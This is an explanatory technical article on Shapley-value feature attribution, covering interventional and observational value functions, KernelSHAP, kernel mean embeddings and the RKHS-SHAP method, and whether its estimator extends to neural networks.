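# Can kernel-based Shapley attribution be extended to neural networks and other general models?

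## What are Shapley values, kernel methods and mean embeddings?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and since the early 2000s machine-learning researchers have used it to explain predictions. They treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and the rule assigns each feature a share of the output. In principle the rule works for any model, but it requires computing many averages of the model's output, each with some of the features missing.

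Kernel methods are models that predict by comparing a new input with stored training examples. For these models the averages have a short algebraic form, which *RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses as the basis for an attribution method. Whether the same approach can work for a neural network depends on which parts of it apply to Shapley values in general and which apply only to kernels.

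### Dividing a prediction among its features

Take a model $f$ with $d$ input features, numbered $D=\{1,\dots,d\}$. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features treated as known, while the others count as absent. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. When feature $i$ joins the coalition, the output changes by $\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the feature's marginal contribution. That change usually depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could arrive:

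$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{s}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=s,\ i\notin S}\Delta_i(S).$$

The inner sum runs over the coalitions of size $s$ that lack feature $i$, and the outer sum over the possible sizes. Each coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/d$, and the coalitions of one size share that weight equally.

With two features, the sum has two terms. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 10 with no information, 30 with only income, 20 with only age, and 60 with both. Income raises the score by 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Age raises it by 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the full rise from 10 to 60. Together, the features raise the score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values split those 20 points evenly.

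Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same share.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

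(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers null players.) The axioms determine a unique value once someone has chosen $v$, but they don't restrict that choice.

### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

Most models cannot accept an input with gaps in it. One could retrain the model on every subset of features and use those predictions as $v(S)$, but the number of retrainings grows exponentially. The usual alternative is to fill the gaps from a sample of other inputs, the background data, and average the outputs. Two definitions dominate. Write $x$ for the input to be explained, $x_S$ for its values on $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features, now random. The interventional value is

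$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where the absent features follow their marginal distribution, without regard to $x_S$. To estimate it, one overwrites each background point with the explained point's values on $S$, runs the model on the resulting hybrid input, and averages. The observational value is

$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big],$$

which averages only over values of the absent features that occur together with $x_S$. If the known and absent features are independent, the two definitions agree. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the popular SHAP framework, defined their values by the conditional average and then approximated it by the marginal one, assuming independence. Much of the later argument is about whether that approximation was a shortcut or the right definition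 all along.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, took the second view. Their example has two binary features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and a model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ that does not use feature 2. For the input $(1,1)$, learning feature 2 alone reveals feature 1, so the observational average rises from 1/2 to 1. Feature 2 then receives a Shapley value of 1/4, the same as feature 1. Under the interventional definition, feature 2 receives 0 and feature 1 receives 1/2. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so finding the effect of one input means setting it by hand, which breaks its dependence on the others. Setting $x_S$ this way gives the marginal average, whatever the causal relations among the features in the outside world.

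Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, objected that hybrid inputs are often impossible. In census data, for example, a hybrid can combine "never married" with "husband" (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019). Training barely constrains a model's behaviour on such inputs, yet interventional values depend on it. Frye and colleagues fine-tuned an income-predicting neural network to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value of sex fell to zero. Observational values were similar for both networks. They also built an outlier-detection task in which five features were known to be responsible. Interventional values failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational values had a much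 lower error rate.

In both the census result and the two-feature example, the model does not use a feature directly but gets its information from correlated ones. Janzing and colleagues count credit for such a feature as an error, while Frye and colleagues count the lack of credit as one. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In their test on a logistic regression of loan defaults, resetting the features that interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster than resetting those that observational values ranked highest. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value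 $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is the effect of resetting feature $i$ to its mean. A biologist cares more about the data than about one fitted model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes drove drug response, observational values recovered more of the true genes from a sparse linear model than interventional values did.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers one compromise, which keeps the intervention but evaluates the model only in regions where data plausibly lie. Chen and colleagues seem right that the two standard definitions suit different questions. The observational value is also harder to compute, because it requires a conditional distribution that nobody has observed directly, while the interventional value requires only background points and model runs.

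### Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also popularised a way to obtain all $d$ Shapley values at once. It fits an additive model $u(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$ to the values of the coalitions by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{S\subseteq D}w(S)\big(u(S)-v(S)\big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With these weights, the fitted coefficient $\beta_i$ equals $\phi_i$ exactly. This result is older than SHAP. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for observational Shapley values, credits it to Charnes and colleagues in 1988 as well as to Lundberg and Lee. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three and 1/8 for coalitions of two. For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact there, which means that $\beta_0=v(\varnothing)$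 and the other coefficients sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$. Software either imposes these two constraints directly or replaces the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

In the credit example, the constraints give $\beta_0=10$ and $\beta_1+\beta_2=50$. The two one-feature coalitions have equal weight, so we minimise $(\beta_1-20)^2+(\beta_2-10)^2$. The solution is $\beta_1=30$ and $\beta_2=20$, the same values as before.

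This method is called KernelSHAP. The "kernel" in its name is the weighting function $w(S)$ and is unrelated to kernel methods, as Chau and colleagues point out in a footnote. KernelSHAP runs on any model that returns an output for an input. According to the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it uses the interventional value by default.

An exact fit needs $v(S)$ for every coalition. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe how the method avoids this by drawing coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$, and fitting the regression to the sample. For a fixed set of coalitions the solution has the form

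$$\beta=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top W\mathbf{v},$$

where each row of $Z$ records which features are in a coalition, $W$ holds the weights and $\mathbf{v}$ holds the coalition values. The explained model enters only through $\mathbf{v}$. Anyone with a better way to estimate coalition values can therefore put them into the same regression and leave everything else alone.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

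In kernel methods, a kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product between transformed versions of them. For inputs with two features, the squared dot product $\langle x,x'\rangle^2$ is the dot product of the vectors $(x_1^2,\,x_2^2,\,\sqrt2\,x_1x_2)$ built from each input. A linear method that uses this kernel in place of the dot product therefore fits quadratic functions without computing those vectors. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) states that such a transformation exists whenever $k$ is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j)\ge 0$ for any points and real coefficients. The most familiar example is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

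Every kernel of this kind generates exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The space consists of weighted sums of the functions $k(x,\cdot)$, together with the limits of such sums. It has an inner product with the reproducing property:

$$f(x)=\langle f,\,k(x,\cdot)\rangle.$$

Evaluating a function at a point means taking its inner product with a fixed element of the space, the kernel centred at that point. It follows that $|f(x)|\le\sqrt{k(x,x)}\,\|f\|$, where $\|f\|$ is the RKHS norm, so two functions that are close in norm also have close values at every point. This is not generally true in ordinary spaces of square-integrable functions. The trade-off is that an RKHS excludes many functions. Muandet and colleagues note that the Gaussian kernel's RKHS excludes even nonzero constant functions.

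A model trained in an RKHS has a very particular shape. Suppose that training minimises some loss on $n$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ plus a penalty that grows with the RKHS norm. The representer theorem, which *Kernel methods in machine learning* traces to Kimeldorf and Wahba, then guarantees that some best solution can be written as

$$f(x)=\alpha_1\,k(x,x_1)+\cdots+\alpha_n\,k(x,x_n).$$

A fitted kernel model is thus a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, so $n$ weights determine it even when the space has infinitely many dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short proof. Any candidate $f$ can be split into a part built from the kernels at the training points and a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the orthogonal part is zero at every training point, so it cannot reduce the loss. It can only increase the norm, so the best solution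 has no orthogonal part. With squared loss, the method is called kernel ridge regression and the weights have the closed form $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training points, $y$ is the vector of labels and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

A product kernel multiplies one kernel per feature:

$$k(x,x')=\prod_{j=1}^d k_j(x_j,x'_j).$$

The Gaussian kernel is a product of one-feature kernels, because the exponential of a sum of squared differences is a product of exponentials. With a product kernel, the similarity of two inputs is their similarity on $S$ times their similarity on the absent features, for any coalition $S$. This helps with attribution because one can hold the first factor fixed and average the second. Restricting the kernel to a product loses little flexibility, because if each one-feature kernel can approximate any continuous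 function of its feature, the product can approximate any continuous function of all of them.

### Averages as inner products

Since evaluating a function in the RKHS is an inner product, so is averaging it. The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the average of the kernels centred at its points:

$$\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\big[k(X,\cdot)\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[f(X)]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle\ \text{ for every } f \text{ in the RKHS.}$$

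The mean embedding $\mu_P$ represents the distribution $P$ as a single element of the space, and its inner product with any function $f$ in the space is the average of $f$ under $P$. Given a sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the estimate is $\hat\mu_P=\frac1n\sum_i k(x_i,\cdot)$, and its inner product with $f$ is the sample average of $f(x_i)$. The kernel determines how much information about the distribution the embedding keeps. With a plain dot product, $\mu_P$ keeps only the mean. With characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, different distributions always have different embeddings.

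For a marginal distribution, then, the embedding reproduces an average that anyone could have computed directly. Conditional distributions are where it does something new, because there is usually no sample to average. If feature values are continuous, perhaps no background point matches $x_S$ exactly. Write $X$ for the variables one conditions on and $Y$ for the rest. The conditional mean embedding is the average kernel of $Y$ given $X=x$, and its estimate from $n$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ is

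$$\hat\mu_{Y|X=x}=\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i(x)\,l(y_i,\cdot),\qquad \beta(x)=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x,$$

where $l$ is a kernel on $Y$, $K$ holds the kernel values among the $x_i$, and $\mathbf{k}_x$ holds their similarities to $x$. The formula is ridge regression again, with the kernels of $Y$ in the role of labels. An estimated conditional average of a function $g$ in the space of $l$ is then $\sum_i\beta_i(x)\,g(y_i)$: every background point contributes, with an embedding weight that tends to be larger when its known features resemble those of the explained input.

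For example, suppose two background points have known feature values 0 and 1, the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma=1$, and $n\lambda=0.1$. For an explained input with the value 0, the embedding weights are about 0.87 and 0.07. If $g$ equals 10 at the first point and 20 at the second, the conditional estimate is about 10.1, compared with a plain average of 15. For an explained input at $-1$, outside the range of the data, the weights are about 0.69 and $-0.26$. The weights need not be positive or sum to one, so they are not probabilities, and the estimate can fall outside the range of the $g$ values.

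Conditional embeddings also converge more slowly than marginal ones. Muandet and colleagues report an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for marginal embeddings and, in an early analysis, of order $(n\lambda)^{-1/2}+\lambda^{1/2}$ for conditional ones, which becomes $n^{-1/4}$ with the best choice of $\lambda$. A hundred times more data would cut the marginal error tenfold but the conditional error only about threefold. The theory also assumes that the conditional average, as a function of $x$, lies in an RKHS, which can fail even in simple cases. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the conditional average is a constant, and the Gaussian RKHS contains no nonzero constants. The ridge term $\lambda$ keeps the estimate usable in such cases.

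### Two separate costs

In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) distinguish two difficulties in computing Shapley values for a model, and progress on one does not imply progress on the other.

The first task is to estimate $v(S)$ for a single coalition. With 1,000 background points, an interventional value takes 1,000 runs of the model. An observational value needs a conditional distribution that depends on the coalition and the input being explained. Methods that fit this distribution and then sample from it must draw new samples for each input, because samples drawn for one input's known features are wrong for another's. Conditional mean embeddings avoid both density estimation and sampling.

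The second is the number of coalitions, $2^d$. Twenty features give 1,048,576 coalitions, and at 1,000 model runs each, exact interventional values for one prediction would take about a billion runs. Thirty features would take about a thousand times as many. Sampling coalitions in the KernelSHAP regression makes the computation feasible but introduces some error, and RKHS-SHAP does the same. RKHS-SHAP's contribution is to the first problem, so an extension to neural networks would have to prove useful there.

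## How does Shapley attribution for kernel methods work, and what was left open?

The usual way to estimate a coalition's value is to run the model on many filled-in inputs and average the results. RKHS-SHAP replaces those runs with a calculation on kernel matrices. Chau and colleagues posted the method in October 2021 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. The method computes both interventional and observational values, but the model must belong to the RKHS of a known kernel. Kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, its counterpart for classification, qualify.

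### The value function as an inner product

Chau and colleagues fix the coalition $S$ and the input $x$ being explained, and let the model $f$ vary, whereas most accounts of Shapley values fix the model and vary the coalition. The value function then becomes a functional, which takes a function and returns a number, written $v_{x,S}(f)$.

Under both the interventional and the observational definition, this functional is linear, because the average of $f+g$ is the average of $f$ plus the average of $g$. It is also bounded, meaning that some constant $C$ satisfies $|v_{x,S}(f)|\le C\|f\|$ for every $f$ in the space. This holds because the output of $f$ at any input $z$ is at most $\sqrt{k(z,z)}\,\|f\|$ in size, and an average cannot exceed the largest output. For the Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z)=1$ for every $z$, so $C=1$ works.

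The Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about Hilbert spaces, states that every bounded linear functional is an inner product with one fixed element of the space, called its representer. For each input and coalition there is therefore an element $\nu_{x,S}$ with

$$v_{x,S}(f)=\langle f,\nu_{x,S}\rangle\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in the RKHS.}$$

With a product kernel, finding the representer takes two lines. The kernel centred at a hybrid input splits into a factor for the known features and a factor for the absent ones. Write this product of functions as $k_S(x_S,\cdot)\otimes k_{\bar S}(X_{\bar S},\cdot)$, where the tensor sign $\otimes$ means that the two factors act on different features. By the reproducing property,

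$$f(x_S,X_{\bar S})=\big\langle f,\;k_S(x_S,\cdot)\otimes k_{\bar S}(X_{\bar S},\cdot)\big\rangle.$$

Now average both sides. On the right, only the last factor is random, so the average moves inside and turns that factor into a mean embedding:

$$\nu^{\text{int}}_{x,S}=k_S(x_S,\cdot)\otimes\mu_{X_{\bar S}},\qquad \nu^{\text{obs}}_{x,S}=k_S(x_S,\cdot)\otimes\mu_{X_{\bar S}|X_S=x_S}.$$

The definitions of the interventional and observational representers differ only in the embedding of the absent features, which is marginal for the first and conditional for the second.

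### The closed-form estimates

To get numbers, substitute the fitted model $f=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,\cdot)$ and the sample versions of the embeddings. The method uses the training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as background data. Inner products of tensor products multiply factor by factor, so the interventional estimate is

$$\hat v^{\text{int}}_{x}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k_S(x_i,x)\,\Big[\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n k_{\bar S}(x_i,x_j)\Big].$$

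Each training point contributes its model weight, times its similarity to the explained input on the known features, times its average similarity to the background data on the absent features. The observational estimate replaces the plain average with embedding weights:

$$\hat v^{\text{obs}}_{x}(S)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k_S(x_i,x)\,\Big[\sum_{j=1}^n\beta_j(x_S)\,k_{\bar S}(x_i,x_j)\Big],\qquad \beta(x_S)=(K_S+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_S(x).$$

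Here $K_S$ contains the similarities among training points, and $\mathbf{k}_S(x)$ contains their similarities to the input being explained, both computed using only the features in $S$.

Swapping the order of the sums makes both formulas easier to interpret. For a fixed $j$, the sum over $i$ is just the model's output at the hybrid input that joins $x_S$ to the absent features of $x_j$. Both estimates therefore have the form

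$$\hat v_x(S)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,f(x_S,x_{j,\bar S}),$$

with $w_j=1/n$ for the interventional value and $w_j=\beta_j(x_S)$ for the observational one. The observational estimate still involves hybrid inputs, including implausible ones, and relies on the embedding weights to keep their influence small.

For example, suppose a model has two training points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with weights 10 and 20 and a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$. Only the first feature of the explained input is known, and its value is 0. The two hybrids are $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the model outputs about 17.4 and 18.2. The interventional value is their average, 17.8. With a ridge term of $n\lambda=0.1$, the embedding weights are about 0.87 and 0.07, as in the earlier example, and the observational estimate is 16.4. This estimate is below both outputs because the weights add up to only 0.94. The ridge penalty causes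 this shrinkage, which does not reflect how the features depend on each other.

The last step is the regression from KernelSHAP. Put the estimated values in a matrix $\hat V$ with one row per coalition and one column per explained input. The Shapley values of all the inputs are then

$$\Phi=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top W\hat V.$$

The matrix in front of $\hat V$ depends only on the coalitions, so one calculation serves every input.

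### Kernels that are not products

Some common kernels do not split by feature. One is the Matérn kernel, an alternative to the Gaussian that allows rougher functions. For these, Chau and colleagues embed the distribution of the whole input given $x_S$, instead of the distribution of the absent features alone. The observational estimate becomes

$$\bar v_x(S)=\mathbf{k}_S(x)^\top(K_S+n\lambda I)^{-1}K\alpha,$$

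where $K$ is the kernel matrix on all features. The product $K\alpha$ is the list of the model's outputs at the training points, so the formula reduces to $\sum_j\beta_j(x_S)\,f(x_j)$. It weights the model's outputs on real data points and involves no hybrid inputs at all. In the two-point example, the second output is now $f(1,1)\approx 23.7$ instead of $f(0,1)\approx 18.2$, and the estimate is 16.8.

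Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (*Explaining the Uncertain*, 2023) write the estimate in this form for Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of kernel ridge regression. They describe it as the estimate that RKHS-SHAP uses, though it matches only the version for general kernels, because the version for product kernels evaluates the model at hybrids.

Dropping the product assumption has several drawbacks. It requires choosing a kernel and a lengthscale (the $\sigma$ of the Gaussian kernel) for every subset of features, whereas a product kernel needs only one lengthscale per feature. The regression used to estimate the embedding also gets harder. With 100 features, 99 of them known, a product kernel leaves a function of one variable to average, while the general version must handle functions of all 100. The general formula also does not use the fact that the known features are part of the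 input, so even when every feature is known, it returns a ridge-smoothed approximation of $f(x)$ instead of the exact value.

Chau and colleagues tried this version on Matérn models of diabetes progression and house prices. For diabetes, the three most important features were the same as with a Gaussian kernel. For house prices, the share of land zoned for large lots ranked first with the Gaussian kernel but not with the Matérn kernel. They attribute this change to the two models relying on that feature to different degrees. They may be right, but the estimator changed along with the model, so either or both could explain the difference.

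### What the closed form avoids

The closed form removes the need to fit a conditional distribution and sample from it for each explained input. Chau and colleagues also object to fitting the distribution on principle, citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's maxim that one should avoid solving a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one. Fitting a conditional density is the more general problem here because the density determines the average of every function, while an explanation needs the average of only one.

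The maxim is also a partial objection to their own method. In the supplement to the published paper, they compare it with the approach of Frye and colleagues, who train a neural network to predict the model's output from the known features alone. That network learns the conditional average of one model's output, whereas the embedding aims to represent the full conditional distribution, a more general problem than a single explanation requires. This generality adds little computation, because the embedding weights come from the same linear system for every function. But the same kernel and ridge penalty must then be used for every function, even though smooth and rough models may work best with different ones.

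In exchange, the representer does not depend on the model. It uses the explained input, the coalition, the kernel and the background data, and $f$ enters only when one takes the inner product. Someone who refits the model with the same kernel on the same inputs can keep all the embeddings and change only the weights $\alpha$. The same is true of the Shapley value itself, which is a weighted sum of coalition values and so has a representer of its own:

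$$\phi_{x,i}=\frac1d\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(\nu_{x,S\cup\{i\}}-\nu_{x,S}\big).$$

Chau and colleagues use this representer to prove that similar inputs receive similar attributions and to build a training penalty that limits a chosen feature's influence.

The method avoids "an exponential number of densities" by replacing each density with a linear system, but it must still solve one system per coalition. This does save work, because each solution can be reused for every explained input.

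Solving one of these systems exactly takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Two standard approximations, random Fourier features and the Nyström method, reduce this to about $b^3+b^2n$ by replacing the kernel with a dot product between short vectors of length $b$. With 50,000 points and $b=500$, this is roughly 10,000 times fewer operations.

### The test on banana-shaped data

Testing an estimator of observational values requires data whose conditional averages are known, which rules out most real datasets. Chau and colleagues therefore simulated 3,000 points from a two-feature distribution shaped like a banana. The first feature, $X_1$, is normal with variance 10. The second is a curved function of the first plus standard normal noise $Z_2$:

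$$X_2=A+Z_2,\qquad A=\frac{X_1^2-10}{b}.$$

Small values of $b$ bend the banana-shaped distribution sharply, and large values flatten it until the features are almost independent. The function to learn is $f=A+X_2$. Its interventional Shapley values are $A$ for the first feature and $X_2$ for the second. The experiment fitted a kernel ridge regression for each of five values of $b$ from 1 to 100. It compared the estimated Shapley values with the theoretical ones using $R^2$, averaged over ten runs.

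RKHS-SHAP and KernelSHAP necessarily had identical scores for interventional values, because both average the model over the same hybrid inputs. KernelSHAP evaluates the model at each hybrid input and then averages the outputs, while RKHS-SHAP averages the kernels first and evaluates once.

For observational values, Chau and colleagues compared RKHS-SHAP with a method that fits a multivariate Gaussian to the features and samples the absent ones from it. RKHS-SHAP scored higher at every value of $b$, and they conclude that it benefits from making no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But the curvature makes the task impossible for a Gaussian. Large positive and large negative values of $X_1$ raise $X_2$ equally, so the two features are uncorrelated at every $b$. A fitted Gaussian captures only correlations, so the method treats the features as independent and returns something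 close to the interventional values. The result shows that the embedding detects a dependence that the Gaussian cannot, but it is little evidence of how the embedding would compare with a more flexible density model.

The theoretical values also contain a mistake. The supplement gives the average of $f$ given $X_2=x_2$ as $2x_2$, which would require the average of $A$ given $X_2=x_2$ to be $x_2$. But $X_2$ includes the noise $Z_2$ as well as $A$, so some of any observed value is noise. The best linear prediction of $A$ from $x_2$ is

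$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)+1}\,x_2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(A)=\frac{200}{b^2}.$$

At $b=1$ the fraction is 0.995, and the published formula is nearly right. The fraction falls to 0.67 at $b=10$ and 0.02 at $b=100$, where the correct average is close to $x_2$, about half the published figure. The result at $b=1$, the most curved case, therefore supports the conclusion that RKHS-SHAP was more accurate than the Gaussian method. At the flat end, where $b$ is large, the scores were measured against the wrong target, so a higher score is not evidence of accuracy.

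### Run times and real datasets

A second experiment timed the methods on 100 to 5,000 points from the most curved banana. Both versions of RKHS-SHAP were much faster than both sampling methods, and the observational version was slower than the interventional one because it has to invert a matrix. The authors gave KernelSHAP the full training set as background data to compare the methods at equal accuracy. This is reasonable, but KernelSHAP's documentation recommends a subsample, and users who follow it would see a smaller difference in speed.

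The closed form is faster than KernelSHAP only because it can separate the known features from the absent ones inside the model, so an extension needs the same separation to keep the speed. Suppose we want interventional values for one coalition at all 3,000 points. KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box, so it evaluates 3,000 hybrids for each of the 3,000 inputs. Each evaluation compares the hybrid with 3,000 training points, for a total of 27 billion kernel evaluations. In the closed form, the bracketed average over absent features does not depend on the explained input, so it is computed once, with 9 million evaluations. The similarities on the known features take another 9 million. The closed form therefore gives the same answers with 1,500 times fewer evaluations.

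The supplement also applies RKHS-SHAP to six real datasets, with a Gaussian kernel throughout:

| Dataset | Instances | Features | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression | 442 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 12 | 4,096 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 1.1 billion |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 8 | 256 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 16,384 |
| League of Legends matches | 1,800,000 | 71 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

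For breast cancer, the authors sampled 10,000 coalitions, about one in every 107,000 possible coalitions. The largest task, predicting who wins matches of an online game, would need a kernel matrix with more than three trillion entries, so the calculation has to be approximated.

The explanations looked sensible. Blood glucose was the top predictor of diabetes, a high crime rate lowered predicted house prices, and deaths and assists per minute mattered most in the game. An earlier analysis of the game data used TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for tree models, to explain an ensemble of decision trees. It found a similar ranking, except that the trees relied more on gold earned per minute. The authors acknowledge that neither ranking can be called more correct, because the models differ and nobody knows the true observational values for real data. These runs show that the method can handle large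 datasets, but they do not test its accuracy.

### How later work used the method

In their conclusion, Chau and colleagues note that the method applies only to functions that come from kernel methods. They suggest extending it to more general models "using the same paradigm" but do not describe the extension. Later studies that build on RKHS-SHAP have mostly kept to kernel models.

Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, adapted kernel-based Shapley attribution to models that predict which of two items a person will prefer. Their definition of a coalition's value works for any preference model. But to estimate that value, they restrict themselves to functions in the RKHS of a special kernel on pairs of items, because they can write down a representer only in that space.

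*Explaining the Uncertain* extends the method to Gaussian processes, whose predictions come with a measure of uncertainty, and calculates the uncertainty of the Shapley values. The paper warns that its estimators may not carry over to other probabilistic models, such as Bayesian neural networks. It also includes one technique that applies to any model, which trains a Gaussian process on Shapley values computed by another method and uses it to predict the Shapley values of new inputs. The kernel of this process can be built from conditional mean embeddings because they do not depend on the model being explained. On a diabetes dataset with 442 patients, the technique predicted held-out explanations of a neural network more accurately than a random forest or a second neural network did. It still needs another method to compute the original Shapley values.

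*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) uses RKHS-SHAP in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which maps the current state to an action, alongside a critic, which estimates future reward. This paper's method has one actor and two critics, all of them kernel models. RKHS-SHAP divides one critic's estimate among the dimensions of the state, and the resulting attributions set how much each dimension counts in the actor's kernel, so they affect training as well as explain its result.

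On a pendulum swing-up task with a three-dimensional state, this raised the average return to about −140, from −719 for the same design without attributions. Giving every dimension equal weight produced −693, so the improvement came almost entirely from the learned attributions. Soft actor-critic, a standard method based on neural networks, scored about −160. But on a task with a four-legged robot and a 105-dimensional state, every kernel variant levelled off below 1,000, while soft actor-critic reached about 3,764. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of kernel models and leave the combination with deep reinforcement learning to future work. Their attribution method therefore could not explain the neural network, which was clearly the better model on the harder task.

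### Three readings of "the same paradigm"

An extension to neural networks could preserve the estimator, the theory or the speed of RKHS-SHAP. Even in the original method, these do not always occur together. RKHS-SHAP computes the same interventional values as KernelSHAP and differs only in speed. With a Matérn kernel, it keeps the representer but loses the split between known and absent features.

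Keeping the estimator would mean computing embedding weights from the background data as before and applying them to a network's outputs. This calculation is possible because the weights do not depend on the model. Experiments would need to test whether the weighted sum is close to the true conditional average. They should compare the estimator with others that work on any model, since a fitted Gaussian is too weak a baseline.

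Preserving the theory for a neural network is harder. The value function has a representer because the model belongs to the RKHS, and the robustness guarantee is useful only if the model's norm is small. Someone would have to find a kernel whose RKHS contains the network and show that the network's norm in that space is not too large. Benchmark results could neither establish nor refute this.

Preserving the speed would require a substitute for the kernel expansion. A kernel model is a sum of terms that each split into a known part and an absent part, so one can average the absent part once and reuse the result for every input. A standard network mixes its features in the first layer and then applies nonlinear functions, so it has no separate part to average. Unless a particular network has some other useful structure, each hybrid input requires another run of the model.

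## Can the same estimator be run on a neural network's outputs?

RKHS-SHAP's formulas use the coefficients $\alpha$ of a fitted kernel model, which a neural network does not have. But these coefficients affect the estimate only through the model's outputs, so anyone who can run a network can compute the same estimate for it. This algebra does not show whether the estimate converges to the true conditional average when the network lies outside the RKHS.

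### Replacing the coefficients with outputs

Both versions of RKHS-SHAP's observational estimate reduce, as shown earlier, to weighted sums of the model's outputs. The version for product kernels uses hybrid inputs, and the version for general kernels uses the background points themselves:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,f(x_S,x_{j,\bar S})\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,f(x_j),\qquad w=(K_S+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_S(x).$$

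The derivations assume that $f$ belongs to the RKHS, but the sums require only the outputs of $f$. We can therefore explain a network by running it on the same inputs and applying the same embedding weights $w$ to its outputs.

A kernel model usually comes with a kernel that can also supply the weights, but for a network someone has to choose one. This is a smaller change than it may seem because, according to the supplement to *RKHS-SHAP*, the kernel on the known features can already differ in form from the model's own kernel in the general version.

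All of this follows from the published formulas in a few lines, but no paper appears to state it for neural networks or to test RKHS-SHAP's weights on one. *Explaining the Uncertain* has the closest published result, a Gaussian-process version in which the function being averaged still belongs to the RKHS.

### Other methods with the same form

Several known estimators are weighted sums of outputs at hybrid inputs, and they differ only in the weights. KernelSHAP gives every background point the weight $1/n$, which produces the interventional value. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes an empirical method that gives more weight to background points that resemble the explained input. This method predates RKHS-SHAP and works with any model.

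The empirical method first measures how far each background point is from the explained input on the known features, then turns the distance into a weight:

$$D_S(x,x_j)^2=\frac{(x_S-x_{j,S})^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}(x_S-x_{j,S})}{|S|},\qquad w_j\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D_S(x,x_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $\Sigma_S$ is the sample covariance matrix of the known features, which puts features with different units on a common scale. The method keeps just enough of the largest weights to account for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. It then rescales the kept weights to sum to one and uses them to average the model's outputs at the corresponding hybrids.

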